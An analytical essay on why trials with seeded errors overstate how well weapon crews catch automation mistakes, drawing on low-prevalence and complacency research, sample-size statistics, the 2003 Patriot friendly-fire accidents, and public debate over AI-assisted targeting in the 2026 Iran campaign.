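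### How service differs from a trial

Firing on an airliner in a simulator kills no one. Real danger might make operators check more carefully, but it might also make them fire sooner, especially if they believe a missile is heading for them. Higher stakes don't fully overcome inattention to rare events. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards helped people find rare targets, but that target frequency affected their searching more than reward did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prospect of a reward in an experiment is a weak substitute for having lives at stake.

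Participants also know that the test team is recording them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which filming people improved their searching overall, though they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Crews may therefore do worse when no one is observing them.

Trials mostly test how operators handle an engagement. A trial run might last half an hour, while a crew in service may watch a screen for weeks. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. After two friendly-fire accidents with the Patriot missile system in 2003, the general in charge of Army air defence training described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted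 in Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

Crews often arrive at a trial fresh from a course on the console, so they may remember more than a crew that took the course a year ago. But they can also arrive badly prepared. Before a 2006 test of new Patriot software, the crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) Hawley argues that poor preparation makes it impossible to tell whether a bad result comes from the system or the crew.

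The scenarios cover only the failures their writers thought of, and testers sometimes remove the difficult ones. Hawley saw much "re-scripting" in the 2006 test, as planners worked around things the crews couldn't do. He borrows the term "hollow test" from Congress's audit office for an event that meets the requirement to hold a test but yields little information about the system.

Software updates can also cause a system to make mistakes about jets instead of small drones, or to make fewer mistakes. The crew's old habits of checking its output may then no longer be appropriate.

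### People miss rare errors more often

Seeded errors are usually far more common in a trial than real errors are in service. Half of the recommendations in the F-16 experiment were wrong, for example. People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect, so operators may miss a larger share of errors in service than they did in the trial.

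Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for a knife in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. The paper also combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of displays and one with rarer targets, usually in 2% to 5%. Rarity had no reliable effect on discrimination (d′), but people required much more evidence before reporting a target, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations.

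An invented example shows how such a shift could affect a weapon operator. Suppose her d′ for telling wrong labels from correct ones is always 2, and c is her threshold for rejecting a label.

| Threshold c | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 2% |

A higher threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. If one label in 100 is wrong, an operator with a threshold of 0 rejects about 19 correct labels for every wrong one she catches. She will probably become more reluctant to reject labels, and then miss half of the wrong ones.

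Experience may not make an operator less likely to miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who were radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may explain only part of those rates, since a tumour or a hidden weapon can be hard to see however often it appears.

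The average shift may overstate the shift in combat. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The shift was also larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, which operators in combat often don't learn. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people shift the opposite way and become more willing to put an item into a category as that category becomes rarer. Checking a label resembles sorting at least as much as searching, so a trial team should measure the effect for itself by giving some crews many seeded errors and others very few.

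Operators may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most of the misses to this. If they are right, long, dull runs would prepare operators for service better than short, eventful ones.

### Reliable automation makes checking harder

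A 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, held in NASA's technical archive, gave the first experimental evidence of complacency, meaning that people monitor automation too little and miss its failures. Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but became complacent when they had other tasks as well, as weapon operators usually do.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people working by hand. It also reports complacency among experts.

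A better system can therefore make fewer mistakes while its crew catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the trial version of some software gets 500 of every 10,000 labels wrong, and crews catch 80% of the errors, so 100 get through. An update cuts the errors to 100 per 10,000 labels, but crews who now rarely see an error catch only 40% of them, so 60 get through. The update is an improvement, but a team that assumed crews would still catch 80% would have expected only 20 errors to get through.

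Seeding can also improve the performance it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in one display out of ten. When the researchers added 50 displays with many more Ts and told the students after each one where the T was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the added displays contained it. By analogy, a crew that meets a dozen stale identifications in an afternoon may become good at catching them but no better at noticing a wrong altitude.

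### How many seeded errors are enough?

Even if crews behaved the same in combat, a short trial would leave wide uncertainty about how often they catch errors. A 95% interval gives the range of long-run catch rates that are reasonably compatible with a trial's result. The figures below assume that each error is an independent test.

| Wrong labels caught | Compatible long-run catch rates |
|---|---|
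| 2 of 20 | About 1% to 32% |
| 16 of 20 | About 56% to 94% |
| 20 of 20 | At least about 86% |
| 300 of 300 | At least about 99% |

The last two rows use a one-sided 95% bound, because an operator who misses nothing can't do any better. If her true miss rate is m, the chance that she catches all of n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

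For 20 errors, m is about 14%, so an operator with a perfect score could still miss one error in seven in the long run. To bring m down to 1%, the team needs 299 errors with no misses. When the operator misses none, m is approximately 3 divided by the number of errors.

If the team also wants a realistic error rate of 1%, it needs about 30,000 labels to include 300 wrong ones. At one label a minute, that takes 500 hours, and few trials have that much time.

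Spreading the work over ten operators, with 30 errors each, is quicker but doesn't provide 300 independent tests, because each operator brings the same habits to every decision. Suppose one in ten operators in the force approves everything without looking. The chance that a trial of ten randomly chosen operators includes none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, the ten could catch all 300 errors while the force as a whole misses at least 10% of errors.

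Statisticians often adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

effective number = total ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here k is the number of errors per operator, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same operator. If ten operators each see 30 errors and the correlation is only 0.1, the 300 tests are worth about 77 independent ones. If the operators caught 80% of the errors, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points instead of 4.5. Operators in the same crew can also influence each other. And if all ten see the same 30 errors, the trial tests only 30 of the ways the software can be wrong.

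### The Patriot missile in 2003

The Patriot accidents of 2003 are a well-documented case of a weapon failing in combat after years of testing. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley writes that the Army advised against using this mode when it first fielded the system in 1984. Crews then used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The apparent success made the Army overconfident, and in the following years it reduced the crews' experience and training.

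Tests had already revealed the main weaknesses. Hawley reports that the software misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also admitted that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests.

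The Army assumed operators would make up for the misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, no test checked this. Crews had learned to do nearly the opposite. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, states that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms.

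On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not answer the identification query, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other traffic when they fired on the Tornado and killed both airmen.

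The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the Patriot's rules of engagement and the Tornado's faulty identification equipment. It thought the software would probably have changed the label if the crew had waited. The board concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion.

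The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. They may be timing from different events. The difference matters because a crew might have time to ask a neighbouring battery for help in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired immediately. There was no enemy missile, and the interceptor's own seeker guided it into a Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. A log of this engagement could show a human order just before the launch, although the officer had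 not decided to shoot at anything.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in which it was used. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The 60 or so Patriot units probably had millions of opportunities between them to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If the chance of an error had been one in a million each time, two million opportunities would have produced two errors on average. At that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly passes would have had a 99.9% chance of producing none.

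Patriot's friendly-fire record looks much worse per engagement than per sortie. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft (18%), which is a warning about trusting a decision to fire. But those were two losses in 41,000 sorties (about 0.005%), so a trial could easily miss the problem.

After the Army changed the software, the command arrangements and the training, crews in the 2006 test still fired on friendly aircraft, or came close to it, far too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents were still occurring in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so he has some stake in this interpretation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board separately reached the same conclusion about crews trained to trust the system.

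### Measuring decisions in service

A trial can't establish how crews will behave later, so a force also needs to measure them in service. It can log how long each decision took, which data the operator opened and what she overrode. Without good records, it may never learn what went wrong. The Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

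Trial logs provide a useful baseline. If crews opened the identification page for 70% of proposals in the trial but only 15% three months later, they have probably stopped checking many proposals. An investigator would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as an update that moved the same information to the main screen.

Logs show what operators did but not whether they were right, so the force also has to review targets afterwards. Most reviews concentrate on attacks that caused an outcry. A fairer review would take a random sample of approvals and refusals, and reviewers would form their own view before seeing the software's label. Refusals matter because a force that examines only its strikes will never discover the valid targets it wrongly spared. Even with such a sample, reviewers may not be able to establish whether a destroyed building was a valid target.

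A force could also plant deliberate errors in systems that are in service. Airport scanners do this with Threat Image Projection, which Becker and colleagues describe. It inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. With a weapon, a false target could be fatal if the block on firing failed, and operators might dismiss a real anomaly as another test. Inserting false targets into a planning queue, well before anyone can launch, would be safer than putting them on a live air-defence screen.

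### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 American campaign against Iran made these records a matter of public concern. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, summarises the main figures. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Central Command counts more than 13,000 in 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence and helped to identify and prioritise targets. Anthropic's AI model Claude worked within it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had helped to cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

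None of this shows how long a person spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but with 100 review desks staffed around the clock, each target could have had 2.4 hours of review. Staff may also have prepared some targets long before the war. Cooper's "seconds" may refer to sorting intelligence rather than approving a strike.

The claim that people made the decisions also needs evidence. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer classifies Maven and Claude as decision support, meaning that people ultimately decide. This classification describes who has the authority to decide but doesn't show how they used it.

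Critics allege that review has become too fast to give people real control. Oliverio's report on the September hearing in Congress links to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran, which raised serious questions about the Pentagon's AI targeting. But those questions don't establish that a software recommendation caused the strike or that a reviewer failed to check one.

The military does not appear to have published how long reviews took, which data reviewers opened or how often they rejected a recommendation. It could release totals without revealing individual targets. An independent review of a random sample would be better, but it could not rule out a low error rate. If independent reviewers checked 300 of the 13,000 targets and found no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would still be about 1%, or 130 wrongly chosen targets.

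### When crews learn to satisfy the log

Publishing or enforcing such figures could make them less informative, because once commanders judge crews by an indicator, crews have a reason to improve it even if their decisions get no better.

| Logged indicator | What it can reveal | How a crew could satisfy it without judging |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the evidence | Wait for the minimum time, then approve |
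| Data opened | Decisions made without an essential page | Click through every page |
| Override rate | Crews that never refuse | Refuse a few proposals at random |
| Later review of targets | Wrong decisions | Record vague reasons that fit any outcome |

Drivers of some partly automated cars already pass attention checks without paying attention. These cars check for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, and *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat the check by placing an object on the wheel. Hawley describes a similar problem in Patriot units, where successful rote drills became the working measure of crew readiness, so crews could qualify without learning to question the system.

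Some of this behaviour shows up in the logs. If a force requires 30 seconds of review and a large share of approvals then arrive at 31 seconds, crews are probably just waiting for the time to pass. Crews have less reason to do this if the force uses the logs to find bad displays and impossible workloads before using them to punish individuals. The force should also keep testing whether each indicator still tracks what it is meant to measure. For example, opening the identification page is useful evidence of checking if operators who open it catch more seeded errors in the simulator. If that link disappears after opening the page becomes compulsory, the log shows only that operators followed the rule.
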